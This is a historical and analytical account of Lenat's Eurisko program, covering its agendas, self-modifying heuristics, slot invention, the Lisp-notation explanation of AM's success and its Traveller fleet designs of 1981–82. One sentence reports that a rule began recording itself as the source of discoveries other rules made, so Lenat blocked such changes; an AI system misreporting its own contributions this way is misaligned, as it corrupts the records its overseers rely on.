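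AM kept all its tasks on one agenda, but Eurisko gave each topic its own. It began with eight topics and stayed with one for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of processor time. Lenat reasoned that a new field goes through dull stretches between bursts of discovery, so a program that left at the first dull stretch would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

To place a new task, Eurisko started from the concept involved and followed its generalizations upward until it reached a topic. A task about palindromes went onto two agendas, one for number theory and one for aesthetics. Eurisko could also split and merge agendas. One rule was for splitting any agenda with more than four times the average number of tasks. In one run, Eurisko gave the Traveller fleets an agenda separate from that of the other games, then merged it back days later when it was running out of things to try.

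Before starting the top task on an agenda, Eurisko checked whether the reasons for it still held. For example, the three highest ratings might be 500, 450 and 300. If the check lowers the first to 420, that task goes back into the list and Eurisko checks the one rated 450. If that rating falls only to 440, Eurisko starts the task without checking the third. This shortcut is safe as long as reasons go out of date but new ones rarely appear unprompted, because a check can then lower a rating but hardly ever raise it. User requests joined the agenda as very high-priority tasks, though another task could still come first.

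Eurisko then collected the rules that might help and chose how to run them. If time was short, it checked the IfEnoughTime slots early. If the task was vital, Eurisko might ignore those slots. For a user who liked conjectures, it ran the ThenConjecture slots of all the relevant rules before any of their other actions. AM could not have done this, because its rules mixed conjectures with other actions in their then-parts.

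After running a rule, Eurisko recorded the time and memory used and the new units made. Its review of a task was more elaborate and considered how many of the rules had succeeded, how long they had taken and whether the task deserved another attempt. Eurisko usually returned a failed task to the agenda along with new tasks that might remove the obstacle, and success in one of these was supposed to raise the priority of the original. If no rule could suggest what had gone wrong, Eurisko returned the failed task to the agenda without new tasks.

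### Rules that work on rules

In Eurisko, a heuristic was a unit like any other, so a rule that could improve a mathematical operation could in principle improve a heuristic too. Some programs of the period kept a separate class of metarules, which are rules about how to use or change other rules, but Lenat saw no need for one.

The companion paper on theory formation gives several examples. A rule that Lenat numbers R22 looks for two slots of a concept that can contain the same type of thing. It then writes a new rule, which advises Eurisko to study the cases where the two are equal. Applied to the unit for functions, R22 produced three rules:

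- Study f(x, x), where the two inputs are equal.
- Study the values for which f(x) = x, where the output equals the input.
- Take more interest in a function if it returns the same kind of thing as it accepts.

The R22 example is weak evidence that Eurisko could find rules Lenat had not thought of. AM already had the f(x, x) rule, and the text that R22 inserts into each new rule is a version of that rule with the slot names left blank. The example does show that one general rule could generate several useful ones.

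R26 could also revise itself. It applies when two slots of a concept have the same type of contents and the slot that is usually less interesting is the more interesting one. It then creates a variant of the concept with those contents in the other slot. For an ordinary concept, the things that fail its definition may look more interesting than the things that satisfy it, and R26 then proposes a new concept for the failures. Prime numbers can arise this way, as the numbers that are not products of smaller numbers.

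Eurisko once applied R26 to itself, choosing the slots IfEnoughTime and IfPotentiallyRelevant. Time is usually a minor consideration for a rule, but it mattered a great deal for R26 because R26 was so slow. The result was R26′, a slightly changed version whose quick first check included a test for plenty of processor time. R26′ worked better, and its Worth rose while that of R26 fell. Eurisko eventually archived R26.

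Lenat reports that a surprising fraction of Eurisko's attempts to generalize heuristics produced rules that behaved just like the originals. If Eurisko changed only a rule's English description, for example, the rule's behavior stayed the same. Another heuristic, R19, prompted Eurisko to check for these false generalizations.

Later, Eurisko itself defined a class of metarules, "unfortunately for my philosophy", as Lenat put it. It kept the class because it had detected that these rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat thought the difference made sense, since testing a new rule might require making and testing a dozen concepts. Each rule in the class still worked on both rules and ordinary concepts.

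### The case of H12

Lenat follows one change to a rule, H12, from beginning to end. He says that Eurisko had used the rule many times, but not what it was for.

Eurisko had another heuristic for trying to generalize any operator that it had often used successfully. A heuristic counts as a kind of operator, so this one applied to H12, and Eurisko put the task of generalizing H12 on an agenda. When the task came up, several rules provided ways to do it. One of them detected that the main connective in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot was AND, and made a copy of H12 with OR in its place. Lenat calls this copy H12′.

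Eurisko tried the new rule, H12′, and kept records. H12′ passed its quick first check much more often than H12 had, but it passed the full check no more often, and the first check was not noticeably faster.

The f(x, x) rule in the table above shows how this can happen. With OR in its first check, the rule would consider every operation, including those with only one input, such as squaring. The full check would then reject squaring, which has no second input to compare with the first. The rule would act in the same cases as before, but it would waste more checks.

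Eurisko deleted H12′. It then wrote new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier. Lenat gives three:

- Never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Eurisko treated these rules as probably wrong, or at least too extreme, because each rested on a single failure. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how the rule performed. The ban on replacing AND by OR and a variant of the ban on generalizing IfPotentiallyRelevant eventually became permanent.

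Here Eurisko changed a rule, measured the effect, undid the change and wrote new rules based on the failure. It did this with the same agenda and the same sort of rules that it used for numbers or ships. But H12 ended up no better than before, and the new rules could only save Eurisko some wasted effort the next time it tried to change a heuristic.

The ban on replacing AND with OR is also broader than the evidence supports. The failure involved a quick first check, but the ban covers every If slot, including IfTrulyRelevant. In that slot, the same replacement could make a rule act in new situations, which is what generalizing is supposed to do. Lenat reports that the ban survived its trial, but he gives no figures for the time it saved or the useful changes it may have blocked.

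### Inventing new slots

A set of slots that suits one field may not suit another, so Eurisko had rules for adding slots. Lenat's main example comes from Eurisko's work on computer chip design.

The Parts slot had previously held only a few entries per unit, but now some devices had dozens of parts and a few had hundreds. One of Eurisko's rules was to look for more specialized versions of a slot when that slot's average number of entries reached about three times the average for all slots. Parts met this condition, so Eurisko added the task of dividing it to an agenda.

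When Eurisko reached this task, it used another rule to look for tests that would sort all the existing entries into groups. The rule's suggested groupings were by format, by similar definition or structure, by use and by topic. Grouping by format worked, because gates, doped regions (areas of silicon with added impurities), channels and wires each had a recognizable format. Eurisko then replaced the Parts slot of devices with slots such as Gates and DopedRegions.

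Each new slot had a unit that specified which other units could have that slot, and Eurisko could move the relevant entries into it from the old slot. It could also derive narrower rules about Gates from rules about Parts. Later, Eurisko similarly divided the slot for a device's terminals into one that listed the inputs and another that listed sets of terminals in which exactly one could be an output.

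The division of Parts was useful, but the categories were not new. Lenat's group had written the language Eurisko used to describe devices, and its vocabulary already included terms such as doped regions and channels. Eurisko detected a distinction that already existed in the format of its data and created separate slots for it.

In mathematics, Eurisko invented seven useful new kinds of slot in about 500 hours of running. Only heuristics could have four of them. One of these four was ThenConjecture, and the other three were for testing whether a new function always gave the same result, returned its input unchanged, or was the same as the function Eurisko had made it from. These cases had turned up so often that it was worth having a standard place to test for them. Lenat said such inventions were rare but considered them among the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run,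 because the slots were the vocabulary in which it expressed everything else.

### Changes to the control code

Because its control cycle was stored in units, Eurisko could show a user what it was doing and why, and it could use its records of normal running times to detect when it might be in an endless loop. It could also use timing records to find and correct badly built rules. The quick first check of a rule should take much less time than the full check, but rules that Eurisko had written often broke this requirement.

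The original purpose, unlike these, was to let Eurisko improve its own control code. Lenat reported that every attempt at this "resulted in bugs". He blamed Eurisko's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, among other things.

Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, an unfinished draft, had been more hopeful. He explains that a person could make Eurisko run its least interesting task first, instead of its most interesting, by finding the right unit and changing a "<" to a ">". He says that users were still making almost all the significant changes, but he expected Eurisko to improve itself this way soon. The example shows how easy RLL had made it to carry out a change. But to choose a good change, Eurisko would have had to predict how the altered cycle would affect everything that depended on it.

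Lenat reports that Eurisko could select or modify the method it used to run the rules for a particular task, and that it occasionally put together a new one. This probably worked better than changing the main cycle, where a fault affected every task, because the method affected only the task at hand and was made of familiar parts, such as checking the time limits first or running the conjectures first. Lenat eventually prevented the rules from changing a small part of the program, after one rule began recording itself as the source of discoveries that other rules had made.

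## Why editing Lisp worked for mathematics and failed for heuristics

Once Lenat's group had divided Eurisko's rules into slots, small edits to the rules began to give useful results. This left AM's success unexplained, because AM had made good discoveries by editing definitions that were each stored as a single piece of Lisp. Lenat gave an explanation in his 1983 paper on Eurisko, and *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a conference paper by Lenat and Brown (1983), is devoted to the question. It concludes that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, because a small edit to a mathematical definition written in Lisp often gives another sensible definition, while the same kind of edit to a heuristic usually gives a useless one.

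### Short tests and mathematical concepts

AM defined a concept by a predicate, a piece of code that returns true for examples of the concept and false for everything else. Lenat's example is SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets:

```
(LAMBDA (s)
  (AND (APPLY* (Defn Set) s)
       (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The expression (Defn Set) retrieves the definition of a set. The code applies that definition to s and then to every member of s, and AND requires all the tests to succeed. The collection ((A B) (C)) passes, but (A (B C)) fails because A is not a set.

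To generalize SetOfSets, AM could replace Set with List in both places. The new predicate tests for a list whose members are all lists. It accepts ((A B) (A B)), which the old one rejects because a set has no repeats. AM assumed that the new code defined a concept similar to SetOfSets but more general, and did not need to work out what the code meant. It made a record for the concept and left the search for examples and conjectures to later tasks.

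Other small edits to this code make sense too. Lenat discusses only the one in the first row below, but the rest follow from the code:

| Edit | What the new predicate accepts |
|---|---|
| Replace both mentions of Set with List | lists of lists |
| Replace only the first | lists whose members are all sets |
| Replace only the second | sets whose members are all lists |
| Replace EVERY with SOME | sets with at least one set among their members |
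| Delete the test on the members | sets |
| Replace AND with OR | all sets, and any other collection whose members are all sets |

The last of these is an odd mixture, and deleting the test on the members only reproduces a concept AM already had. But none of the six is nonsense. Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching among "small Lisp predicates", many of which happened to define useful mathematics. He wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

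Lenat credited AM's success in mathematics to the people behind Lisp's notation. John McCarthy, who created Lisp in the late 1950s, took its way of writing functions from the logician Alonzo Church. Lisp programmers, like mathematicians, build new functions by combining old ones and by recursion, defining a function partly in terms of itself. An edit to a Lisp definition is therefore often a step that a mathematician might take. For example, AM found "same size" by deleting a recursive call from the definition of equality, and divisors by composing two operations.

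The definitions also had to be short. If the useful concepts in a field are short expressions in a program's language, the program will find them fairly often, even with little knowledge of the field. This gave Lenat a new explanation for AM's falling hit rate. AM's early definitions were a couple of lines long, but those of its later concepts ran to half a page, and the old edits no longer worked well on them.

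Lenat now listed four possible remedies:

- new ways of editing and combining code
- new heuristics to guide the edits
- new slots or basic functions that would make the definitions short again
- a good way of working with a human expert

Lenat originally meant Eurisko to supply new heuristics, but by 1983 he considered the last two remedies the most powerful. He explained his earlier view by saying that when a notation suits its field, as AM's did at first, the lack of new heuristics appears to be the main problem.

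### The same edits applied to heuristics

Starting in 1976, Lenat tried to have heuristics edit one another, but the attempts failed on page-long rules. The mismatch was worse than the one AM had reached when he abandoned that program. He did not consider changing the notation until 1979. As his group added slots, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same edits began to produce what he called a high percentage of "winners". He noted that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and its solution in a 1968 paper on how to represent problems.

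Lenat described the mismatch as one of size, between editing operations that work well on two lines of code and concepts that each consist of three enormous chunks. The operations, such as composing two functions or weakening a condition, are nearly the same in every field, so almost all the adjustment has to be made in the notation. Lenat suggested dividing the code until each slot held about two lines.

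He gave no formula for the effect of length, but a simple model shows how large it could be. Suppose an edit changes one line of an n-line piece of code, and each other line still fits the changed one with probability p, independently of the rest. The edited code makes sense only if all the other lines fit.

```
Illustrative calculation, assuming p = 0.95

chance that the edited piece makes sense = p^(n - 1)

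 3 lines:   0.95^2   = about 0.90
60 lines:   0.95^59  = about 0.05
```

The drop depends heavily on the assumed probability p. If p is 0.99, the two chances are about 98 per cent and 55 per cent. Length lowers the chance most when the lines depend closely on one another, as they do in most programs.

Dividing a 60-line rule into twenty three-line slots still leaves 60 lines, so in this model slots improve the chance of a successful edit only if changing one slot leaves the others intact. Even if Eurisko's slots met this condition, an edit could still be pointless, as the change to H12 was.

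An edited rule can also be clear and still give bad advice. Elsewhere, Lenat prints a version of AM's rule about tests that rarely succeed, divided into slots. One slot holds the proposed task, which is to find generalizations of the test. If an edit replaces "generalizations" with "specializations" there, the rule will recommend making a test stricter when hardly anything passes it.

Editing works better in mathematics because an edited definition that runs still defines something, even if the concept is dull or has no examples. A heuristic makes a claim about what is worth doing, and that claim can be false. Shorter pieces of code make an edited heuristic more likely to mean something, but they do much less to make it good advice.

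### Keeping the notation suitable

Lenat and Brown argue, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), that the need to revise the slots for each new field also matters for expert systems. Most researchers who wanted to speed up entering knowledge were building better tools for people to use, but Lenat and Brown thought that finding a suitable representation was just as serious a problem.

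Lenat reports that Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The ratio was much higher in mathematics, where it produced 7 useful kinds of slot and 11 valuable heuristics. Eurisko could therefore do some of this work itself, but people had done much of it first. Lenat says that the new language's ties to the study of heuristics came "partly by design and partly by evolution", and he compares this with McCarthy's tying of Lisp to mathematics.

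This comparison weakens the case that Eurisko discovered heuristics independently. If a suitable notation matters more than new heuristics, as Lenat had come to believe, his group had done a large part of the most important work by hand.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

Lenat called his argument "admittedly circular". He had drawn on his experience with AM and Eurisko to list the conditions for successful discovery, including a notation that suits the field, and then used the list to explain that same experience. He said that only further work, in new fields or in more depth in the old ones, could test the argument.

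A clean test is hard because Lenat changed much more than the length of the code. From 1978 he had also worked with Herbert Simon and the mathematician W. W. Bledsoe to condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50. The slots labelled the code as well as shortening it, and Lenat reports no trial that separated the two changes. He also does not say how many edited heuristics failed after the change, so there is no success rate to compare with the failures of 1976.

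The best comparison comes from Eurisko's attempts to modify Lisp programs. Some functions were ordinary Lisp code, and others were units with their code divided among slots. Lenat says that Eurisko succeeded only with the units. The programming language and the field were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. This supports the view that dividing and labelling the code helped, but doesn't show which mattered more.

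Eurisko's work in mathematics was a harder case for the explanation. Even with the improved slots, the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, and that the program's mathematical knowledge might have been organised too rigidly and traditionally. The quality of the notation could then account for both success and failure, so the explanation can fit almost any outcome unless someone can judge how well a notation suits a field before seeing the results.

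### What remains of the discoveries

Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM already had the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic operations. He also warned more generally that anyone studying discovery in an established field starts with the good notation the field has already developed, and that giving a program this notation makes discoveries misleadingly easy.

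Lenat and Brown made another concession in the longer journal version of their paper, which appeared in 1984 and also replied to critics of AM. AM's heuristics relied on basic terms such as "similar to" and "not often", which Lenat had written short pieces of Lisp to compute. While preparing the article, he and Brown realised that this code itself contained a good deal of knowledge about elementary mathematics. In general, it is very hard to say when two things are similar, but a crude test was good enough for AM because it dealt with simple structures such as sets and lists. A program that compared weapons or heuristics would need a different test, written by someone who knew enough about the field.

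Lenat and Brown therefore asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts AM discovered. They answered in terms of form, the way a program writes a concept down, and content, what the concept means. When AM replaced Set with List, it edited only the form, but the content also changed in a sensible way because form and content are closely related in Lisp for this kind of mathematics. A program can make meaningful changes without understanding them when its representation relates form and content this closely.

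On this account, AM's discoveries depended on both its notation and its search. The notation made good concepts common among the short predicates, but AM still had to choose which ones to study. Lenat's most random trial was a hundred times slower, which shows that these choices mattered. But Lenat supplied the heuristics that guided them, so the slowdown is a reason to give the search method more credit, not evidence that AM worked independently.

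Critics also objected that the heuristics were ad hoc rules for particular situations, with no general theory behind them. Lenat and Brown agreed but thought this might be a source of Eurisko's power, especially as a model of human thinking. Eurisko's records offer some support for this view. Eurisko had rules for the most general search methods in artificial intelligence, such as generating candidates and testing them, but Lenat reports that few of these produced anything useful. He found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. But a success that rests on hundreds of specific rules is hard to explain, and Lenat himself needed seven years to arrive at this account of AM.

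### Haase's rival condition

Haase wrote in 1986 that Lenat and Brown's analysis was correct but incomplete. He agreed that small changes to a program's notation should produce meaningful changes in its concepts, a property he called "tightness". But he argued that a discovery program must also preserve tightness as it adds to the vocabulary in which it searches.

Haase pointed out that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one edit away from its starting definitions, and its definition of divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He saw AM's real achievement as defining numbers and primes as concepts in their own right, because these concepts allowed it to focus its later work and identify what was interesting.

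A second calculation with assumed numbers shows how much such focus can save. If 50 edits are possible at every step, there are 50^5, or 312.5 million, sequences of five edits. A program that tries 50 edits, keeps the right result and starts again from there needs only 250 trials to go five steps. This saving depends on recognising the right result each time, which requires good heuristics as well as a good notation.

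In 1987 Haase set his own requirement, "closure", which means that a program must be able to use its new concepts as inputs to the process that produced them. He gives two rules from AM that meet this requirement. One takes two classes that partly overlap and defines the overlap as a new class. Given odd numbers and perfect squares, it would define the class of odd perfect squares, which AM could then compare with a third class in the same way. The other rule restricts an operation to an interesting part of its inputs, as when AM restricted addition to primes. The result is another operation, which AM could restrict again.

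Closure can also help keep definitions short. The code for SetOfSets takes only a few lines because it refers to Set by name. Without a concept of Set, the code would have to include the whole definition of a set twice. A program that turns each useful result into a named concept can use that concept in its next definition.

The two theories differ most clearly over CANONIZE, which AM used only once. Haase's condition can explain why CANONIZE stopped at a bag containing only Ts, because CANONIZE could do nothing with its own output. The length of the definition cannot explain this, since such a bag is very simple to define. Lenat and Brown's theory better explains the failed experiments with heuristics. An edited heuristic was still a heuristic that Lenat's program could edit again, so it met Haase's condition in this basic sense, but the results were terrible.

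Haase did not think closure would be enough to keep a program productive. Even in a search space that met his conditions, most new concepts would lead nowhere, and heuristics that picked out good ones in one field or at one stage would do worse in the next. He therefore agreed with Lenat that a discovery program must eventually study and revise its own heuristics. But he thought Lenat had tried to rely on such revision to keep Eurisko's new concepts usable, and he preferred to build that requirement into the part of the program that formed the concepts. He believed Eurisko had already been moving in this direction, since its rules for changing other rules increasingly dealt with patterns that occur in many fields.

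## The Traveller fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko's best-known results came from designing fleets for a science-fiction war game, a field that was almost new, unlike elementary mathematics. Lenat won the 1981 tournament in San Mateo with a fleet that he and the program had designed together, and the 1982 tournament in Baltimore with a nearly opposite kind of fleet.

### The game

Game Designers' Workshop, a company in Normal, Illinois, published Traveller and ran the tournaments. In the contest, called Trillion Credit Squadron, each player designed a fleet of spaceships beforehand on a budget of one trillion credits, then fought with dice and tables. Lenat calls the task naval fleet design and writes of ships sinking, but the game is set in space.

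A ship's design had about 50 parameters, such as armour thickness, engine size and number of weapons. More armour protected a ship but made it heavier and less agile. A bigger engine could make up for this but needed more fuel. Lenat estimated about ten possible values for each parameter, which gives about 10^50 designs for a single ship. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, all of different designs.

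*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a players' forum, reproduces the listing of Lenat's first fleet, and a reply gives the further conditions that a fleet as a whole had to meet that year. It could use technology only up to level 12 on the game's scale and have no more than 200 pilots. It had to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length and refuel by skimming gas from a giant planet, so ships with at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel capacity needed hulls streamlined enough for skimming.

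In battle, each side put some ships in a front line and kept the rest in reserve, where the enemy could not normally reach them. Both sides then fired simultaneously. There was little manoeuvring, so the fleet designs decided most battles, which was partly why Lenat chose the game. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played it or seen anyone play it before the tournament, and Lenat had learned about it by talking to people.

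### Designing fleets by fighting battles

Most of the 146 units that Lenat's group wrote for the game stood for things such as weapons, kinds of damage and ships, but two stood for the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. The group also wrote three heuristics for managing simulated battles. For example, Eurisko could declare a winner early if one side's lead kept growing, or a draw if the two sides' strengths hardly changed for several rounds. The group later added Go and noughts and crosses to make sure that the units about games in general applied to other games too.

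Eurisko started work because its unit for playing a Traveller battle had an empty slot for examples. A general heuristic put the task of finding some on the agenda for games. To make an example, Eurisko had to design fleets and have them fight.

Lenat supplied the first design, a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun, called a spinal mount. The game's designers had concluded that about twenty giant ships were best after running a detailed computer model that used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under fixed limits. Eurisko mutated the fleet by changing such things as the number, size and weapons of the ships, and discarded illegal designs before simulating them.

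At first the mutations were random. After each battle, Eurisko tried to find a design rule that would explain the result:

1. It listed the differences between the two fleets.
2. It framed several general rules, each of which would have been enough to favour the winner.
3. It tested these rules against the records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and let them fight.

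If the winning fleet had both more ships and more armour, either difference could explain the victory. A fleet of many lightly armoured ships could then fight one with a few heavily armoured ships to test which difference mattered. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In those cases, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worths, and tried a very different fleet next.

The surviving rules limited later mutations and favoured more ships, smaller ships and more armour. Agility fell as armour grew heavier, and large numbers of small missile weapons gradually replaced the spinal mounts. Lenat took part throughout. Each morning he removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He put his own share of the credit at 60 per cent.

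The size of this effort is uncertain. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles before the first tournament, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes. Lenat gives the same range but no number of battles, and reports 1,300 hours of processor time.

```
10,000 battles of 2 minutes    =   333 hours
10,000 battles of 30 minutes   = 5,000 hours
1,300 hours for 10,000 battles = 7.8 minutes each
```

These figures are compatible if most battles were short. But the 1,300 hours are Lenat's total up to the time he wrote his paper, which the journal received in August 1982, so they probably include work on the second fleet. Two of the units he prints, for the energy gun and its chances of hitting, date from the afternoon of 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. One computer running 12 hours a night for 30 nights would have provided 360 hours, or about two minutes per battle. Lenat sometimes ran several machines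 at once, and three would have allowed six and a half minutes. Johnson's figure is therefore possible for 1981 if Lenat used several machines, the battles were very short, or he began before he wrote those two units.

### The nearly extreme rule and the lifeboat

The most general rule Eurisko derived from the battles was that the right choice in fleet design is almost always near, but not at, an extreme. Most ships in the 1981 fleet, for example, had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. They had one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100.

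Lenat does not explain why the rule worked, but steps in the game's tables offer one reason. According to a reply to collins355, ships of 20,000 tons or more were easier to hit than those just below that size. Two of the fleet's classes weighed 19,980 and 19,600 tons. Lenat describes a similar step in the rules for crews. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. (No crew in the 1981 listing numbers 101, although the figure for one class is missing, so this trick may belong to the second fleet or to a design that Lenat never entered.)

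Such a rule greatly reduces the search. If each of 50 parameters has ten values, restricting each to its second-lowest or second-highest value cuts the number of designs from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15. That is still far too many to test one by one, and the rule does not indicate which end to choose, so Eurisko needed simulated battles to find out.

Eurisko found its strangest design by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a very small, agile ship, a "lifeboat". The other side destroyed everything else but could not hit the lifeboat, round after round, and so could not finish the battle. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship in its fleet. Another heuristic then led it to search for something that could destroy one.

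The answer was a slow, medium-sized ship with the best available targeting computer and a single enormous particle accelerator. Players seldom used this weapon because its broad beam did little damage to armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim. The ship would have lost quickly to almost any normal opponent. Its only purpose was to destroy lifeboats if the enemy had brought some too.

In his companion paper on theory formation, Lenat instead links the lifeboat to the rule about extreme results, which had led AM to the prime numbers. The rule led Eurisko to try ships with extreme agility, armour or variety of weapons early on. The two accounts are compatible if the rule produced the ship and the accident showed what it was good for.

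The companion paper also credits a fighter design to the heuristic behind f(x, x), which in its general form recommends letting two parts coincide. Players usually brought small fighters to a battle aboard a carrier. Eurisko made the fighter its own carrier, with just enough equipment for the journey, to be thrown away afterwards. Lenat says the program came upon this more or less by accident and did not recognise how good it was. The heuristic also led Eurisko to use warships as fuel tenders. The rules required a fleet to hold its tenders back from the fighting, and a tender that was also a warship could change places with a damaged ship from the front line. The rules allowed this, but other players had done it only in desperation, late in a battle.

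### The fleet of 1981

The listing appeared in the tenth issue of the game's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. A 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, notes that the magazine called the fleet the "most unique" one and did not mention a computer. These are its 96 ships, with the purposes that players have worked out for them:

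| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | Main weapon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | many small missile batteries | main battle line |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | one strong missile battery | lifeboat |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | small missile launchers | unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | huge particle accelerator | killing enemy lifeboats |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | meson gun | killing heavily armoured ships |
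| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | missiles | fuel tender |

The 75 ships of the Eurisko class were the size of cruisers. Their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap and had thick natural armour. Only ten of the fleet's ships were small, and the larger ones carried them. People who know the story only from retellings sometimes wrongly imagine a swarm of tiny fighters.

The listing differs from Lenat's description. He mentions one purely defensive ship with no armour and no weapons, while the listing has seven Wasps, each with a missile battery and the same heavy armour as the main ships. His lifeboat killer has no armour either, but the Queller in the listing has a good deal. He may have been describing earlier versions of these designs, or simplifying.

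Other parts of his account fit the listing well. Of the six classes, only the Garters and Quellers had streamlined hulls. The Garters alone held about 6 per cent of the fuel in the fleet's internal tanks, too little to meet the refuelling requirement, but the two classes together held 13 per cent, which was enough. The lifeboat killers therefore seem to have doubled as fuel tenders. Each Eurisko-class ship also had its own jump drive and could carry ten times its internal fuel in tanks it dropped on arrival. This is probably what Lenat meant by a fighter that was its own carrier.

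The listed prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. They presumably exclude a discount for building many ships to one design. A 20 per cent discount would bring the total to 981 billion.

### Why many small ships beat a few large ones

Most of the other entrants at San Mateo brought about twenty large, agile, lightly armoured ships, each with a spinal mount and many energy weapons. In a typical battle against such a fleet, as Lenat describes it, he lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After the second exchange, he had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After two more, he had 46 and the enemy had 1, and a fifth exchange finished the battle.

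In that first exchange Lenat lost three ships for every one he sank, but his losses were only 16 per cent of his fleet, while the enemy lost 25 per cent. Each exchange reduced the enemy's firepower by a larger share than his own, so his advantage grew.

In the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete, a player who studied the tournaments, explains the result with Lanchester's law, a formula for combat. If every ship can fire at any enemy ship, a fleet's strength is the firepower of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. The number is squared because a larger fleet fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy.

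```
sunk per large ship:          15 / 20 = 0.75
sunk per ship in Lenat's fleet: 5 / 96 = 0.052

advantage of a large ship:    0.75 / 0.052 = about 14
advantage needed to draw:     (96 / 20)^2  = about 23
```

Each large ship was about 14 times as deadly as one of Lenat's, but it needed to be 23 times as deadly. The large ships still fell short if only the 75 of his ships in the main line are counted. By that count they were 11 times as deadly and needed to be 14 times.

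If each surviving ship goes on sinking enemies at the rate of the first exchange, the battle develops as follows:

| After exchange | Lenat's figures | At constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 against 15 | 81 against 15 |
| 2 | 70 against 11 | 70 against 11 |
| 3 | not given | 62 against 7 |
| 4 | 46 against 1 | 56 against 4 |
| 5 | enemy destroyed | 53 against 1 |

Lenat's figures match this exactly for the first two exchanges and then diverge. In the third and fourth exchanges together, an enemy that starts with 11 ships sinks 24. That is more than one per ship in each exchange, whereas earlier every four ships had sunk about three. The later figures may combine different battles or contain an error, but the large ships lose in either case.

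The game's rules made the large ships an even worse bargain. A ship could have only one spinal mount, so twenty large ships could destroy no more than about twenty ships in an exchange, however powerful their guns were. Doug Housman, who ran tournaments of the game and drafted changes to its rules after the first season, says in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) that hits wore spinal mounts down too quickly for them to be worth their price. Missiles, by contrast, cost and weighed nothing, and a launcher never ran out of them.

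Armour protected Lenat's ships from most lesser weapons, and a rule about weapon damage gave them further protection. When a ship took a hit on its weapons, its owner could choose which type to lose, and a type with only one battery lost strength a step at a time. A weak laser could therefore absorb several hits that the missiles would otherwise have taken. Lenat says this was the only reason his ships carried one. The designs look foolish to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Kenneth Hagler, a player in the 1995 discussion, could see why people had laughed at ships with so many weak weapons and so little agility. Hans Rancke-Madsen replied that the extra weapons served as armour.

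### The final of 1981

The tournament had six single-elimination rounds. Lenat's own account shows that his fleet fought the full five exchanges at most once, although he calls such a battle the most common course of events. His second opponent did the calculations and resigned before either side fired, and later opponents resigned in the first or second exchange. Most battles in the tournament took two to four hours, while most of his took a few minutes. The evidence for the fleet's strength therefore comes largely from the simulations and from the calculations of opponents who resigned.

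In the final Lenat met a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. A battle between two such fleets could go on almost indefinitely. One player in *Eurisko and TCS* calculates that if two copies of Lenat's main line fought, each would be repairing damage as fast as it was inflicted after about 65 rounds. Long battles were a problem in the first season. Housman reports some of more than 400 rounds, and one of 550, without a winner.

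But the other finalist had no lifeboats and nothing that could hit one. Lenat explained that if the battle went badly for Eurisko's fleet, he would leave a single fast ship in the front line and withdraw the others into reserve. The enemy could not hit that ship, and could not reach the reserve while it was there. The damaged ships would repair themselves and return to the line, in effect starting the battle again. Lenat could repeat this until he happened to be winning, then let the battle run to its end. His opponent checked the calculations and surrendered.

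So nobody found out which fleet would have won by firing. Pete thinks the written rules allowed the tactic, but he considers it far outside any idea of realistic combat. He wishes a referee had forbidden it and let the two fleets fight, though he adds that Lenat might still have won. Players in the same thread also argue about the drop tanks. One says the fleet should never have qualified, because its ships could not jump home. Another quotes the rule in reply, which required a fleet to be capable of the jump but did not require it to leave afterwards.

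### New rules and a new fleet

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat said that players could no longer repair damaged ships during a battle, which made lifeboats almost useless. Ships could no longer change places with tenders so quickly, the self-transporting fighter became illegal, and large weapons became much cheaper. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. In 1981, he said, that would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning design.

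He probably had an idea of what was coming. A copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, survives among Lenat's own computer files from Stanford. Several of its proposals would have affected the fleet of 1981:

| Feature of the 1981 fleet | Housman's proposal |
|---|---|
| Repairs behind a lifeboat | no repairs in tournament play |
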